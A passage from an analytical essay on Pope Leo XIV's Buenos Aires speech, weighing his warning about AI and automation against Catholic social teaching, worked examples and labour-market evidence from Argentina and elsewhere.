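The example leaves out the costs of installing the machine and dismissing the worker, which give her some protection. It also shows that exploitation and exclusion are less separate than Francis suggested, because as the machine gets cheaper, it first lowers the highest wage she can win and only later replaces her. Automation can therefore weaken a worker's bargaining power even if it never replaces her.

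In the first two situations, a union or a minimum wage of $550 could improve her pay. In the third, a higher minimum wage would only give the employer another reason to buy the machine. She needs a different job or another source of income.

### The delivery rider and the call-centre worker

A rider who delivers meals for an app in Buenos Aires gets his orders from the app, which also sets his pay and can block his account. He supplies his own bicycle and bears the cost of accidents. By Francis's distinction, he is exploited if his pay is unfairly low, but not discarded, because the company still needs someone to carry the food. Riders for the delivery company Rappi used that need as leverage in July 2018, when they stopped taking orders in Buenos Aires in one of the region's first strikes by app couriers. They later formed a union.

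However, the company needs riders as a group but can treat any one of them as disposable. If this rider complains alone, the app can give his orders to someone else within seconds, especially when many unemployed people are willing to take his place. This is the best reason for riders to organise, and it fits Leo's request that unions reach out to workers in precarious jobs.

Once a call-centre worker's employer has given her calls to an AI system that works, the company loses nothing if she refuses to answer the phone. She had more power a few months earlier, when it still needed staff to handle calls and correct the system's mistakes, so a union has to negotiate retraining and compensation before the change. Afterwards she can count on severance pay, which in Argentina is roughly a month's wages for each year of service, and on whatever help she gets from colleagues whose jobs the company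 still needs.

But her dismissal alone doesn't show that she has been discarded in Francis's full sense. That depends on how many other jobs are closed to her and for how long. Her employer no longer needs her, but a clinic or a travel agency might. If she is 28 and finds similar work within two months, she has had a temporary setback. Francis's description fits her well if she is 57 and every employer in the city has bought the same system.

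People whom no employer needs can find other kinds of power. In June 1996 residents of Cutral Có and Plaza Huincul, two oil towns in Patagonia, blocked the highway after thousands of them had lost their jobs through the privatisation of the State oil company. They had no employer to strike against, but after several days of the blockade the provincial governor came to negotiate. Unemployed people across Argentina copied the tactic, and some of today's popular movements grew out of these protests. However, road blocks harm bystanders, and a government can suppress them more easily than a strike. Within days of taking office in December 2023, Milei's government ordered the police to clear blocked roads.

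### Has growth drawn poor people in?

Defenders of free markets can answer Francis with the strong argument that growth has included far more people than it has thrown away. By the World Bank's measure of $3 a day, the number of people in extreme poverty fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to a little over 800 million in 2025, although the world's population grew by about half. Many of those who escaped, especially in China, left small farms for hard, badly paid factory jobs. In Robinson's terms, they were better off exploited than ignored, and their wages later rose.

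Francis answered in *Fratelli tutti* that such claims judge poverty by the standards of the past. This is a weak reply to the World Bank's figures, because someone who can now afford enough food is better off by any standard. He made a better argument in *Evangelii gaudium*, where he criticised "trickle-down" theories. In the English translation he denies that free-market growth "inevitably" brings inclusion, while the Spanish says "*por sí mismo*" (by itself). China's growth also relied on public schooling, roads and an earlier redistribution of land, so it doesn't show that markets alone are enough. But Francis went too far when he added that the facts had never confirmed the theory, because market reforms helped bring hundreds of millions of people into paid work. Leo XIV's view that business can drive inclusion if it serves the common good is easier to defend.

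Argentina's recent figures show why income alone is a poor guide to inclusion. The official poverty rate was 41.7% in the second half of 2023, when Milei took office. It rose to 52.9% in early 2024 and fell to 31.6% in the first half of 2025, mainly because inflation dropped sharply. Yet Correo's *Privar a una persona del trabajo es herir su dignidad* (2026) cites a count by CEPA, a think tank critical of the government, of 465,811 registered private jobs lost under Milei. Someone who loses a factory job and starts delivering meals through an app may still earn enough to stay above the poverty line, but she no longer has a contract, a pension or a union, and the company that runs the app can close her account.

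## The warning about AI and automation

Several newspapers led their reports on the speech with Leo's brief warning about AI. In the extract that Pokorowski gives, Leo says that the challenges of artificial intelligence and deregulated automation can put many jobs at risk, that technology must always be subject to ethics, and that an algorithm cannot replace human discernment or the intrinsic value of a worker's presence and effort. Employment figures could support or undermine the claim about jobs, but not the claim about ethics, which is a rule about how people should behave. The claim about algorithms could be either a forecast or a moral judgement.

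### What "deregulated" describes

Leo gave the speech in Spanish, and in the key phrase, *de la inteligencia artificial y de la automatización desregulada*, the adjective fairly clearly describes only automation. It is singular and directly follows *automatización*, and the repeated *de la* separates the two nouns. Describing both would normally require the plural, *desreguladas*. El Pregonero's shorter version of the sentence also has the singular. So Leo warned about deregulated automation and about AI in general.

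Some headlines added a condition to Leo's warning by suggesting that AI threatens jobs only where governments fail to regulate it. Gestión's *El papa advierte que la inteligencia artificial desregulada puede poner en riesgo* (2026) and Open Magazine's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Unregulated AI Puts Jobs and Workers’ Dignity* (2026) both call AI unregulated, while NoticiasNet's *León XIV alertó sobre los riesgos de la IA en el trabajo* (2026) refers to AI and automation "without regulation". Leo was probably right not to include this condition, because most AI regulation concerns safety, privacy and discrimination and leaves companies free to decide how many people they employ. A bank can obey laws that require it to test its software for bias and tell customers when they are talking to a machine, and still close its call centre.

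"Deregulated" also differs from "unregulated", because it implies that someone has removed rules. In Argentina the word is hard to separate from President Milei, who set up a Ministry of Deregulation and State Transformation in 2024, and Open Magazine treats Leo's remarks as directed at him. But Argentina never had many rules on automation itself for Milei to remove. Leo may have meant the labour laws that make it slower and more expensive to dismiss people, or simply automation that governments leave to the market, an approach popes criticised long before Milei.

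Leo warned that AI and automation can put jobs at risk, but he did not forecast how many would be lost or when. According to NoticiasNet, he also asked states to prevent a massive loss of jobs, which suggests he was thinking of more than a few occupations.

*Presencialidad*, the word he used for "presence", could also mislead, because Spanish speakers use it mostly for attending work or classes in person, a sense that became common during the pandemic. La Nación's *Qué dijo el Papa León XIV sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) quotes the whole phrase, in which Leo contrasts the worker with an algorithm, so he was hardly criticising people who work from home. In the English version he posted on X, he wrote that an algorithm cannot replace "a worker's value" and did not mention presence or effort. That claim is easier to defend, because workers do not lose their value when they are ill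 or when a task takes them little effort.

### Replacement, management and judgement

The passage combines three worries that concern different people. The first is that a machine will do someone's job. The second is that the worker will keep the job but software will dictate what to do and how fast. The third, which concerns people whether or not they work, is that institutions will let algorithms make decisions that belong to human conscience, such as whether to release a prisoner.

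John Paul II had already described the first two in *Laborem exercens*. He called technology the worker's ally, but wrote that it can almost become an enemy when machines take people's jobs or when people become slaves to the machine. *Work without workers?*, an article from the Jesuits' social justice secretariat (SJES), describes how some software now does this by assigning tasks, monitoring performance, adjusting pay and ending contracts without any human judgement. Its examples are a warehouse worker whose every movement an algorithm tracks, a delivery driver who loses his account without explanation, and a professor whose performance is scored by a system that has no contact with students.

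Solving one of these problems can make another worse. If robots replace warehouse workers, nobody has to keep up with the software's pace, but the workers lose their jobs. If a court keeps a clerk only to sign a computer's recommendations, the clerk still has a job, but no person is making the decisions.

The worries can overlap in recruitment. At a Spanish conference on *Magnifica humanitas*, the general secretary of Comisiones Obreras, one of the country's two largest unions, said that employers already let AI do much of the deliberation over whom to hire, according to Fundación Pablo VI's *Iglesia, sindicatos, empresarios y tecnología se unen para desarmar la IA*. When the software rejects an applicant, perhaps no person has read her application, and she may get the same answer from every employer that bought the same product, even though she has not lost a job to a machine.

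### Is "cannot replace" a prediction?

Leo's sentence could mean that algorithms will never be good enough to do without people. A commentary in the Catholic Herald (2025) made a similar prediction, arguing that because algorithms lack discernment, intuition and moral judgement, automated systems will still need human oversight and people will move into more refined decision-making roles.

This is already a poor prediction about tasks. AI agents now finish many professional tasks on their own, including programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the companies that use them don't ask whether the agent has moral judgement. The hardest decisions may still need a person, but a defence of workers that depends on what machines can't yet do will need revising every year.

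The other reading is moral, and holds that people should not hand over some decisions even to an algorithm that gives the same answers as a good judge, and that workers matter whether or not a machine outperforms them. The wording favours this reading, because a thing with intrinsic value is valuable in itself and not only for its results, so better results can't replace it. For example, a recorded message would not replace a son's visit to his father's bedside, even if it were clearer and kinder than anything he would manage to say there.

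"Discernment" has a similar implication. In Catholic usage, it means working out what is right to do in a particular case, through prayer and close attention to the circumstances. The person who discerns also takes responsibility for the answer. An algorithm can recommend that an official refuse a claim, but only people can be to blame for the refusal, unless AI systems turn out to be moral agents.

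The moral claim holds however much AI improves, but it also establishes less. An employer can agree that a machine has no intrinsic value and still buy one. If the value of a worker's presence always ruled out replacing her, it would have been wrong to replace lift attendants or the people who emptied cesspits by hand. Leo can't mean that, since he accepts that technology is not in itself hostile to people. He needs to distinguish between work where it matters that a person does it, such as judging or comforting, and work where only the worker matters. In the second case, society owes the worker something but does not have to preserve the task.

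### A cooperative and a sorting robot

Suppose a waste pickers' cooperative has 40 members, ten of whom sort material on a conveyor belt. It sells $20,000 of material a month and shares the money equally, so each member gets $500. A company offers to rent the cooperative a sorting robot for $1,500 a month. Cameras film the belt, software identifies each item, and a mechanical arm picks out the bottles and cans. Recycling plants in richer countries already use such machines. This robot can do the work of six people.

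The prediction that algorithms cannot replace people is wrong here, because the robot can tell one plastic from another well enough to do the job. Taking people off the belt, where they handle broken glass and used needles, does not seem wrong in itself, and the moral issue is what happens to the six.

If the six members leave, the other 34 share $18,500 and get about $544 each. If they stay and collect more material, which sells for another $2,500, all 40 share $21,000 and get $525 each. Keeping the six leaves everyone better off than before, but the other 34 would each earn about $19 more by removing them. Shared ownership therefore protects the six only if their colleagues care about more than their own share. Leo's rule that technology must be subject to ethics applies to this kind of choice, because the robot makes both outcomes possible and the members have to pick one.

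A worker's presence matters more in other parts of the job. Some cooperatives in Buenos Aires send members door to door to explain how to separate rubbish. A chatbot could give the same information, but a resident who has met the woman who sorts his rubbish may be more careful about throwing in broken glass. The cooperative could measure that benefit. If her presence also has intrinsic value, that value would exist even if the resident's habits stayed the same, but it would be harder to use when arguing with the city council about money.

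The greater danger may come from outside. If the city gave the rubbish to a private firm with 20 robots, all 40 members would lose their income without being dismissed. Labour law would not help them, because the firm never employed them.

### An agency that uses AI to decide benefits

*Cuando una máquina decide por nosotros, ¿quién responde por sus errores?* (Diario Sabemos, 2026) reports that AI already influences decisions about public assistance and employment. If an agency lets an AI system decide claims for unemployment benefit, the system can also replace much of the staff's work. It can read the documents, apply the rules consistently and answer within minutes, which is an advantage to someone who can't pay the rent.

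Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows how automation can go wrong. From 2016 to 2019 the government sent automated letters demanding money from benefit recipients it thought had hidden part of their income. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI. It took a person's yearly income from the tax office and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The calculation would spread her A$13,000 across the year as A$500 a fortnight, including the fortnights in which she earned nothing, so she would appear to have cheated. People with irregular work were the most likely victims, and the government eventually repaid more than A$700 million.

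Before the scheme, staff normally checked such cases with employers. A single question about when the student had worked would have cleared her. But human judgement failed too, because ministers and officials chose the calculation and kept using it after people warned them it was wrong. A good AI system might even have spotted the mistake. The automation let the people in charge avoid facing each claimant, while the claimant had to prove her innocence.

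Adding a human reviewer at the end does not necessarily solve the problem, because the reviewer may not exercise discernment. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Staff could overrule the computer, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. A clerk with a long queue and no training in how the system works has little reason to disagree with it.

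Leo's moral claim therefore requires a person who has the time and authority to change the result and who answers for it, not just someone who signs it. The agency could still let the system approve claims by itself but require a person to decide before it refuses a claim or demands money back. A mistaken refusal can leave a family without food, which is a more serious harm than the small cost to the public of a mistaken payment.

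### *Magnifica humanitas* on work and AI

Leo's fullest treatment of AI is in *Magnifica humanitas*, and he cited two sections of it early in the Buenos Aires speech. In the official text, he refers to section 150 when he says that work still builds up society through everyone's contribution, however much circumstances and the structure of work change. This bears on AI because some people expect machines to make human work unnecessary. Leo's reasoning implies that AI can change what people do but not their need to contribute. He would still have to explain how people could contribute if most had no paid job.

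Leo took from section 84 his remark that benefiting some people by shifting costs onto vulnerable communities is not real progress. The remark can serve as a test for automation. A company that replaces 200 packers with machines saves their wages, but their families lose income and local shops lose customers. If the packers were already poor, the company has shifted costs onto a vulnerable community, and its higher profits are not progress in Leo's sense.

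One difficulty with the test is that almost every useful invention has put someone out of work, and cheaper goods help poor people too. Leo would condemn most of economic history unless he allowed the winners to compensate the losers. The test also applies less strongly to some kinds of automation. Well-paid programmers who lose their jobs to AI may suffer, but they usually have savings and qualifications, so section 84 gives less reason to object to replacing them than to replacing the packers.

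Fundación Pablo VI describes the future of work as one of the encyclical's main subjects. Leo discusses jobs that AI could eliminate or take over, many of them in culture and creative work. He also warns against the temptation to leave workers at the mercy of an algorithm's decisions. In section 173, which SJES cites, he returns to the child labour behind the minerals in the devices that run AI. AI has increased demand for these children's work, so a count of lost jobs would leave out the harm to them.

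Levin writes in *Pope Leo’s First AI Encyclical*, a summary and critique, that Leo appreciates the benefits of AI but forcefully criticises people who would use it to exploit others. Levin calls the encyclical wise and practical.

When presenting the encyclical on 25 May 2026, Leo XIV (2026) recalled the Church's work for nuclear disarmament, argued that every great technical power needs "adequate moral discernment and public control", and then drew the comparison with AI. The comparison fits the most powerful systems, which only a few companies can build, better than it fits AI in the workplace. Inspectors can count warheads, but thousands of ordinary firms can buy software that ranks applicants or sets shifts, and controlling its use would be closer to labour inspection than to arms control.

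The encyclical extends the universal destination of goods to algorithms and data, which affects policy too. People have to label thousands of pictures of rubbish before a sorting robot can recognise a bottle. If the resulting software carries a social mortgage, its owner owes something to other people, perhaps including the waste pickers it replaces. Leo's principle does not specify how much the owner owes, or whether to meet this obligation through taxes, lower prices or free access.

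Stang (2026) notes in *Mundo laboral, inteligencia artificial y justicia social* that Leo also calls for proactive measures against exclusion as technology advances. Acting early matters because a call-centre worker, for example, can learn a new trade more easily while she still has a wage than after a year without one.

### The six initiatives of September 2026

Less than two months before the speech, Leo backed an international agenda of six initiatives on the impact of AI, according to Perfil's *El papa León XIV apoyó seis iniciativas para afrontar el impacto* (2026). The agenda covers automation's effects on employment, care work, young people and *territorios*, a word Latin American activists and clergy use for local areas and the communities that live in them. Leo also warned against letting algorithms make decisions that belong to human conscience, so he was already linking that danger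 to the loss of jobs.

These groups are worth looking at separately because national employment figures can hide what happens to them. Companies often automate the simple tasks they used to give beginners. Experienced staff may then keep their jobs while young people lose the chance to learn the trade. A town that depends on one employer can collapse, as Marienthal did when its mill closed, even if the country gains jobs overall.

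Automation could either increase or reduce paid care work. Machines still struggle to wash and dress a frail old man, so people who lose office jobs may find work as carers. But a family that has lost an income may no longer be able to pay a carer, and in most homes a woman would then do the work unpaid. In Buenos Aires, Leo praised housework and unpaid childcare, which fits this part of the agenda, although he did not connect it with AI there.

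Leo gave the agenda his moral support but did not make its proposals part of Catholic social teaching. A Catholic could accept everything in *Magnifica humanitas* and still think some of the six initiatives would not work.

### What Francis had said about AI and work

In *Laudato si'* (2015), Francis wrote that the goal should not be for technology to increasingly replace human work, because people have a vocation to work and losing it would harm humanity. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, he warned that AI was taking over jobs that only people used to do, and that a few might benefit greatly while many became poorer. He also imagined AI systems deciding who gets a mortgage, a job, asylum or social assistance.

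In June 2024 Francis became the first pope to address a G7 summit. He called AI both exciting and fearsome, and said one possible benefit was that machines could take over arduous work. Most of his argument concerned the difference between a choice and a decision. He said a machine can choose among options by a rule or a statistical calculation, but a human being can decide, which involves the heart and practical wisdom. He wanted people to keep control over AI's choices and called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

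Francis's main example was software that helps judges decide whether to let prisoners serve their sentences at home. It estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend from data such as the type of offence and behaviour in prison. Francis objected that people develop and can surprise everyone with their actions, and that a machine can't take this into account.

There is strong evidence on the other side from a similar decision, whether judges in New York City should release defendants before trial. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) estimates that an algorithm could reduce the number in jail by up to 42% without any increase in crime. If so, leaving these decisions entirely to judges keeps many people in jail for no benefit. The distinction between choice and decision still has some use, because the algorithm predicts who is dangerous, but somebody has to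 decide how much danger justifies jailing a person whom no court has convicted. Francis would have had a better case if he had accepted the software's help with the prediction and left the second question to people.

The most detailed Vatican text on the subject before *Magnifica humanitas* was *Antiqua et nova*, a note that the departments for doctrine and for culture and education published in January 2025 with Francis's approval. *Antiqua et nova* says that AI often makes workers adapt to the speed of machines, when machines should support the workers. It says AI can also take away people's skills, put them under automated surveillance and confine them to repetitive tasks. The note also denies that human intelligence consists mainly in completing tasks. This supports the moral reading of Leo's sentence about algorithms, because a better machine could replace human beings if their value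 lay in the tasks they complete.

*Antiqua et nova* warns against AI that replaces workers when it could complement them. Brookings' *The unexpected visionary*, an essay on Francis's view of AI, makes the same distinction by citing Steve Jobs, who called computers bicycles for the mind because a bicycle makes a person far more efficient without replacing them. But a courier on a bicycle can deliver as much as several on foot, so if there are no more parcels than before, the others lose their work. Whether a tool complements or replaces workers depends partly on demand for what they produce, which the tool's designers can't determine.

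### Automation and informal workers

Leo's warning adds very little to these texts apart from its setting. Francis had mostly discussed AI with political leaders and experts, and informal work with the popular movements, although he connected the two subjects in 2024 when he cited automation as a reason for a basic income. Leo had told the movements in 2025 that the usual focus on AI and robotics was a view from the centre. In Buenos Aires, he discussed automation in the same speech as land, housing and work, to an audience that included both employers and waste pickers.

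Putting the two subjects together makes sense because automation can hurt informal workers even if no machine does their work. Suppose 1,000 riders in a city share 10,000 food deliveries a day, or ten each. If 200 people lose office jobs to AI and start delivering meals, each rider gets about eight. The same can happen to street vendors and waste pickers, since anyone can take up these trades without an employer's permission. AI may also help some of them, for example by letting a vendor who writes badly send a good complaint to the council, but it can't give her more customers if her neighbours have lost their wages.

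Leo's wording also leaves a gap in this setting. "Deregulated" automation suggests that better regulation would protect workers, but the usual protections, such as severance pay, employer retraining and union consultation, depend on an employment contract. They would help the office worker who loses her job to AI, but not the rider who loses a sixth of his deliveries when she and 199 others start doing the same work.

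## What is known about AI and jobs in Argentina and elsewhere

Leo warned about what AI could do to jobs, so estimates of how many jobs it could affect are relevant even where few people have lost work to it. Evidence on whether people are already losing jobs to AI comes mostly from rich countries. There is very little from Argentina, partly because few firms there use AI and partly because the country has lost jobs since 2023 for other reasons.

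### From exposure to job loss

Most of the large numbers in the news measure exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or assist with. Exposure leads to displacement, in which workers lose their jobs or part of their work, only if employers hand those tasks to machines (automation) and then need fewer people for the work that remains. Displacement causes a net job loss only if it exceeds the number of new jobs created elsewhere.

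A hypothetical insurance office in Rosario has 20 claims clerks. AI could do or help with 60% of their tasks, so all 20 jobs count as exposed. The company finds the software reliable for half of those tasks and automates 30% of the work, leaving enough for 14 clerks. But faster payments attract customers, claims rise by a fifth, and the company needs 17 clerks. Three are about to retire, so it leaves their posts empty and dismisses nobody. If a software firm hires two people to maintain the system, the net loss is one job.

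If claims had stayed the same and nobody had been close to retirement, the company could have dismissed six clerks, and the exposure figure would have been the same. In the original example, three young people who might have replaced the retiring clerks still have to look for work elsewhere, and no count of layoffs will include them. Exposure figures also leave out people who lose income although AI can't do their work, such as a woman who sells lunches outside the office.

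### How exposed are Argentine jobs?

The newest worldwide estimates come from *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a working paper by researchers at the World Bank and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labour agency. They used an index that scores how far generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and computer code, could automate each of nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's official classification of occupations. The scores draw on a survey of 1,640 workers, expert checks and AI modelling.

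The index then sorts occupations by their average score and by how much the scores vary between tasks. If the average is high and the scores vary little, AI could do most of the job, so automation is the main risk. If the average is lower and the scores vary a lot, AI could take over some tasks while people do the rest. Economists call this augmentation, because the worker may get more done with AI's help. The researchers also counted how many people hold each kind of job in 135 countries.

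Researchers found that about 17% of jobs worldwide lean towards augmentation and about 8% towards automation. In upper-middle-income countries, the World Bank's category for Argentina, more working women (about 10%) than men (6%) hold jobs that lean towards automation, largely because women do more of the clerical work. Exposure is also higher among younger workers, at 10.4% for those aged 16 to 35 and 4.3% for those aged 56 to 65.

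An earlier study, published by the ILO and the World Bank in 2024, focused on Latin America and the Caribbean. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) summarises its results. Generative AI could affect 26% to 38% of jobs, depending on the country. It could make workers more productive in 8% to 14% of jobs, while 2% to 5% face a serious risk of automation. The 2024 study left many of the other exposed jobs unclassified because their future depended on how the technology developed. The share of jobs that AI could affect was higher in Argentina than in the rest of the region, at 44%, but the country's labour survey covers only the larger cities, where office work is more common.

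The Argentine government's *Impacto de la Inteligencia Artificial generativa en el empleo asalariado registrado* gives a much higher estimate for part of the workforce, classing 54% of formal private-sector jobs as vulnerable. RIAL, a network of labour ministries in the Americas, puts this at about three million jobs and explains that a job counts as vulnerable if generative AI could automate at least half of its tasks. By this test, 99% of managers and 91% of professionals are highly exposed, but only 6% of unskilled workers are. These figures are not forecasts of job losses. RIAL calls exposure "a theoretical ceiling", which assumes that firms adopt AI everywhere it is technically possible. The estimate also leaves out public employees and informal workers, who together make up most of the workforce.

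Estimates for the capital are higher still. iProUP's *Por qué el 66,9% del empleo porteño está expuesto* (2026) reports that two thirds of employment in the city of Buenos Aires is exposed. Ámbito's *CABA se convirtió en la primera ciudad del mundo* (2026) reports that the city's Economic and Social Council calculated an average exposure score of 0.353, above the national and American averages. A city where most jobs are moderately exposed could have both numbers, because the score measures the average degree of exposure, not the share of jobs exposed.

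Much of the disagreement over how many jobs are exposed to AI comes from the choice of threshold. In a study of Chile, Mexico and Peru that Montes-Rojas and colleagues cite, about three quarters of jobs count as exposed if AI could affect at least 10% of their tasks. At a 40% threshold, the share falls to between 6% and 20%.

These estimates could be too high or too low. Most of them assume that an accounts clerk does the same tasks in Argentina as in Sweden. Gmyrek and colleagues compared skills surveys from 46 countries and found that workers in poorer countries do fewer of the analytical tasks that generative AI is good at, even within the same occupation. The usual method therefore exaggerates exposure in those countries. But the 2024 regional estimates relied on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. AI agents can now finish whole assignments that GPT-4 could only help with, so some of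 the unclassified jobs probably now belong in the automation group. It isn't clear which error is larger.

The studies agree more about who is exposed. Ciaschi, Falcone and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential Distributive Impact of AI-driven Labor Changes in Latin America*, applied four exposure indices to household surveys from 14 countries. Formal workers were consistently more exposed than informal workers, women more than men, and younger people more than older people. Educated and well-paid workers also tended to be more exposed, but this pattern was less clear in the indices that allow for AI helping workers as well as replacing them.

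### From eight million jobs to 420,000

The regional percentages give very different numbers when applied to Argentina's workforce. Punto Biz's *El desempleo avanzó 0,1 puntos en el segundo trimestre* (2026) reports figures from INDEC, the national statistics institute, that put unemployment at 7.9% in the second quarter of 2026, or about 1.8 million people when projected to the whole country. That implies a labour force of about 22.8 million, of whom about 21 million have jobs.

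| What the figure measures | Share of jobs | Number of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to generative AI | 26–38% | 5.5–8.0 million |
| At serious risk of automation | 2–5% | 420,000–1,050,000 |
| Lost if one in ten jobs at serious risk disappears | 0.2–0.5% | 42,000–105,000 |

The regional study's highest estimate of exposed jobs is 19 times its lowest estimate of jobs at serious risk of automation. The newer ILO shares, 10% of women and 6% of men, would put about 1.6 million Argentine jobs in the group that leans towards automation. That group is broader than the regional study's group at serious risk, so the two results do not contradict each other.

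The last row is an illustration, not a forecast. Its one-in-ten figure is a rough guess at what could happen while few firms use AI. Goldman Sachs ranked Argentina last of 28 economies in AI adoption, with usage below 10%, according to Ámbito's *Argentina quedó última en un ranking de adopción de inteligencia artificial* (2026). For comparison, El Día Online's *El desempleo se mantuvo y creció la informalidad durante el primer trimestre* (2026) reports a seasonally adjusted loss of 52,000 jobs in Argentina's main urban areas in a single quarter.

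Leo's phrase "many jobs" is therefore reasonable. Even 420,000 job losses would raise the number of unemployed Argentines by almost a quarter if they happened at once and none of those workers found other work. But the estimates don't support a claim that AI is about to eliminate a third of the country's jobs.

### What has happened so far

The clearest sign of displacement is among young people in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records to follow workers in occupations with different levels of exposure to AI. Gmyrek and colleagues report that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by about 13% relative to their less exposed peers. The comparison accounts for changes that affected a whole firm, so a company doing badly would not explain the result. The adjustment came mostly through fewer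 jobs rather than lower pay.

Freelancers have also lost work. Gmyrek and colleagues cite research that found a 21% fall in online job postings for tasks such as writing and coding, compared with manual work. Early effects are likely in freelance work because a client who starts using a chatbot can stop hiring a translator without dismissing anyone. They also cite American evidence that demand for workers falls when AI can do more of their tasks on average, but rises when its abilities are concentrated in a few tasks. This supports the distinction between automation and augmentation that their index relies on.

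Other studies have found little or no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They ruled out average effects larger than 1% on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. People who used chatbots saved only about 3% of their working time. At Yale's Budget Lab, Gimbel and colleagues (2025) compared changes in the mix of American occupations since ChatGPT with those that followed the arrival of computers and the internet. The mix was changing only slightly faster than it had in those earlier periods, and the change had begun before ChatGPT.

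These results can be reconciled. A firm that keeps its experienced staff and hires fewer beginners barely changes the average worker's pay or hours. A sharp fall in jobs for 22-year-olds in a few occupations can also be too small to show up in national figures. A seminar presentation at UCEMA (2026), a university in Buenos Aires, similarly concludes that the strongest American evidence is of less junior hiring, not of a general collapse in employment. The Danish data also end before AI agents came into wide use, so they can't rule out larger effects since then.

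Company announcements are a poorer guide, because executives may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway rather than admit to weak sales. But counts of announced layoffs miss the jobs that companies leave unfilled, and the research on young workers suggests that companies do this more often than they lay people off in response to AI.

### Call centres

AI can do much of the work in call centres, and middle-income countries have many of them. Jobs there could disappear even if AI only assists the staff. In a study that Montes-Rojas and colleagues cite, an AI assistant raised customer-support workers' productivity by 15% on average, and the least experienced gained most. With that increase, a call centre would need about 13% fewer people to handle the same number of enquiries.

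The evidence from Latin America comes mostly from interviews. *Voices of change* (2026), a report on the OECD's AI policy website, draws on more than 60 interviews with workers, managers and unions in Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico. It covers fields highly exposed to AI, including call centres, journalism, graphic design and software. The researchers found that firms still made limited use of generative AI, but that it was already changing tasks and raising expectations of how much workers should produce. The interviews can't measure how many jobs have been lost, but they suggest that an Argentine call-centre worker is likely to notice AI first as pressure to handle more enquiries.

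### Why Argentina has lost formal jobs since 2023

Argentina's labour market has deteriorated more than the unemployment rate shows. Punto Biz reports that the rate rose from 7.6% to 7.9% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while the share of the population with a job reached 45%, slightly more than in the previous quarter. However, according to Política Argentina's *El desempleo subió a casi 8% en el segundo trimestre* (2026), informal work rose by 0.4 percentage points over that quarter and formal work fell by 0.2, so all of the growth in employment was informal.

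El Ancasti's *El desempleo en Argentina subió al 7,9% en el segundo trimestre* (2026) reports that informal workers, about 9.5 million people, made up 45% of everyone with a job, up from 43.2% a year earlier. This was the highest share on record, but the current series began only in late 2023, so the figure can't be compared with those from earlier crises.

CIFRA (2026), a research centre of the CTA union federation, looked at a longer period, from early 2023 to early 2026. The number of people with jobs rose by 456,800, but the labour force grew by 735,800, so the number of unemployed people rose by 279,000. CIFRA therefore thinks the quality of jobs has suffered more than their number. Employment could rise despite the large loss of registered private jobs that CEPA reported because someone who loses a factory job and starts selling food from home still counts as employed.

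Most of the known causes of Argentina's job losses are unrelated to AI. President Milei's government halved the official value of the peso in December 2023 and cut public spending sharply, and the economy shrank in 2024. The government also halted most public works, and the construction industry lost tens of thousands of formal jobs within months. Language models can do little of the work in construction. In figures UCEMA presented on how intensively American occupations use AI, construction and mining scored 0.03, compared with 13.72 for computing and mathematics.

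The government also cut more than 50,000 posts in the national administration and State companies by late 2025. It made these cuts to save money and shrink the State, as it said when announcing them, although clerical work in ministries is highly exposed to AI. The government could use AI to cope with having fewer clerks, but its use would then be a result of the job cuts.

Imports are another cause. The government removed many restrictions on them while a strong peso made foreign goods cheap. In November 2025 the appliance maker Whirlpool closed a washing-machine factory in Pilar, near Buenos Aires, that it had opened three years earlier. About 220 people lost their jobs to imports rather than automation, and the company went on selling imported machines in Argentina.

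The economy grew again in 2025, but many formal jobs did not come back. CIFRA attributes this to the kind of growth, because the industries losing ground, such as manufacturing and construction, employ more people for what they produce than oil and mining do.

This complicates the more optimistic argument in *Estructura productiva, exposición a la IA y resiliencia laboral* (Cafferata, 2026), which compares Argentina with the United States. Cafferata argues that economies based more on energy, minerals, food, construction and infrastructure may be more resilient while AI is still spreading, because they have less of the office work that software can do. He is probably right that these economies are less exposed to AI. But an industry can be safe from AI and still lose workers, as construction has, and oil and mining employ too few people to absorb everyone who leaves a factory or an office.

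AI may still have contributed to the fall in Argentina's formal employment in a few occupations. Goldman Sachs found weaker hiring in the industries most exposed to automation but only a limited effect on total employment so far, according to Ámbito. To find out how far this applies in Argentina, researchers would need to compare more and less exposed workers within the same firms, as the American payroll study did. Without such a comparison, it would be a mistake to blame AI for the fall or to conclude that AI has had no effect.

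### Waste pickers, peasants and artisans

Generative AI can do little of the work done by the people Leo praised for organising from below. Gmyrek and colleagues found minimal exposure in agriculture in countries at every level of income, and they write that generative AI can't directly automate manual work. Craft workers, drivers and sales staff are slightly exposed in some countries, but AI could do only a few of their tasks. A potter, for example, might use it to answer customers but not to shape clay. These estimates cover only generative AI, not other machines that could affect the same people, such as a sorting robot at a recycling plant.

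Low exposure to AI also means missing out on its benefits. In Latin America, nearly half of the jobs that generative AI could improve are held by workers who lack the basic digital tools to use it, according to earlier research by Gmyrek and colleagues. Office workers whose jobs AI could automate are usually online already, so poorer countries may experience the disruption before the benefits.

The greater risk to the popular economy is that displaced formal workers will crowd into it. Argentine economists Montes-Rojas and colleagues built a mathematical model of this process, in which formal firms use workers, machinery and imported AI, while the informal sector uses only labour. They simulated a 1% fall in the world price of AI.

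The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and formal workers, meaning how readily firms replace one with the other when prices change. If cheaper AI mainly replaces workers, firms employ fewer of them and those who lose their jobs move into informal work. If it mainly makes workers more useful, formal employment grows and draws people out of informal work.

The model also helps to explain why crowding lowers earnings. Its formula for the price of informal goods and services, relative to formal ones, amounts to:

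price = k × (F ÷ I)^(1/η)

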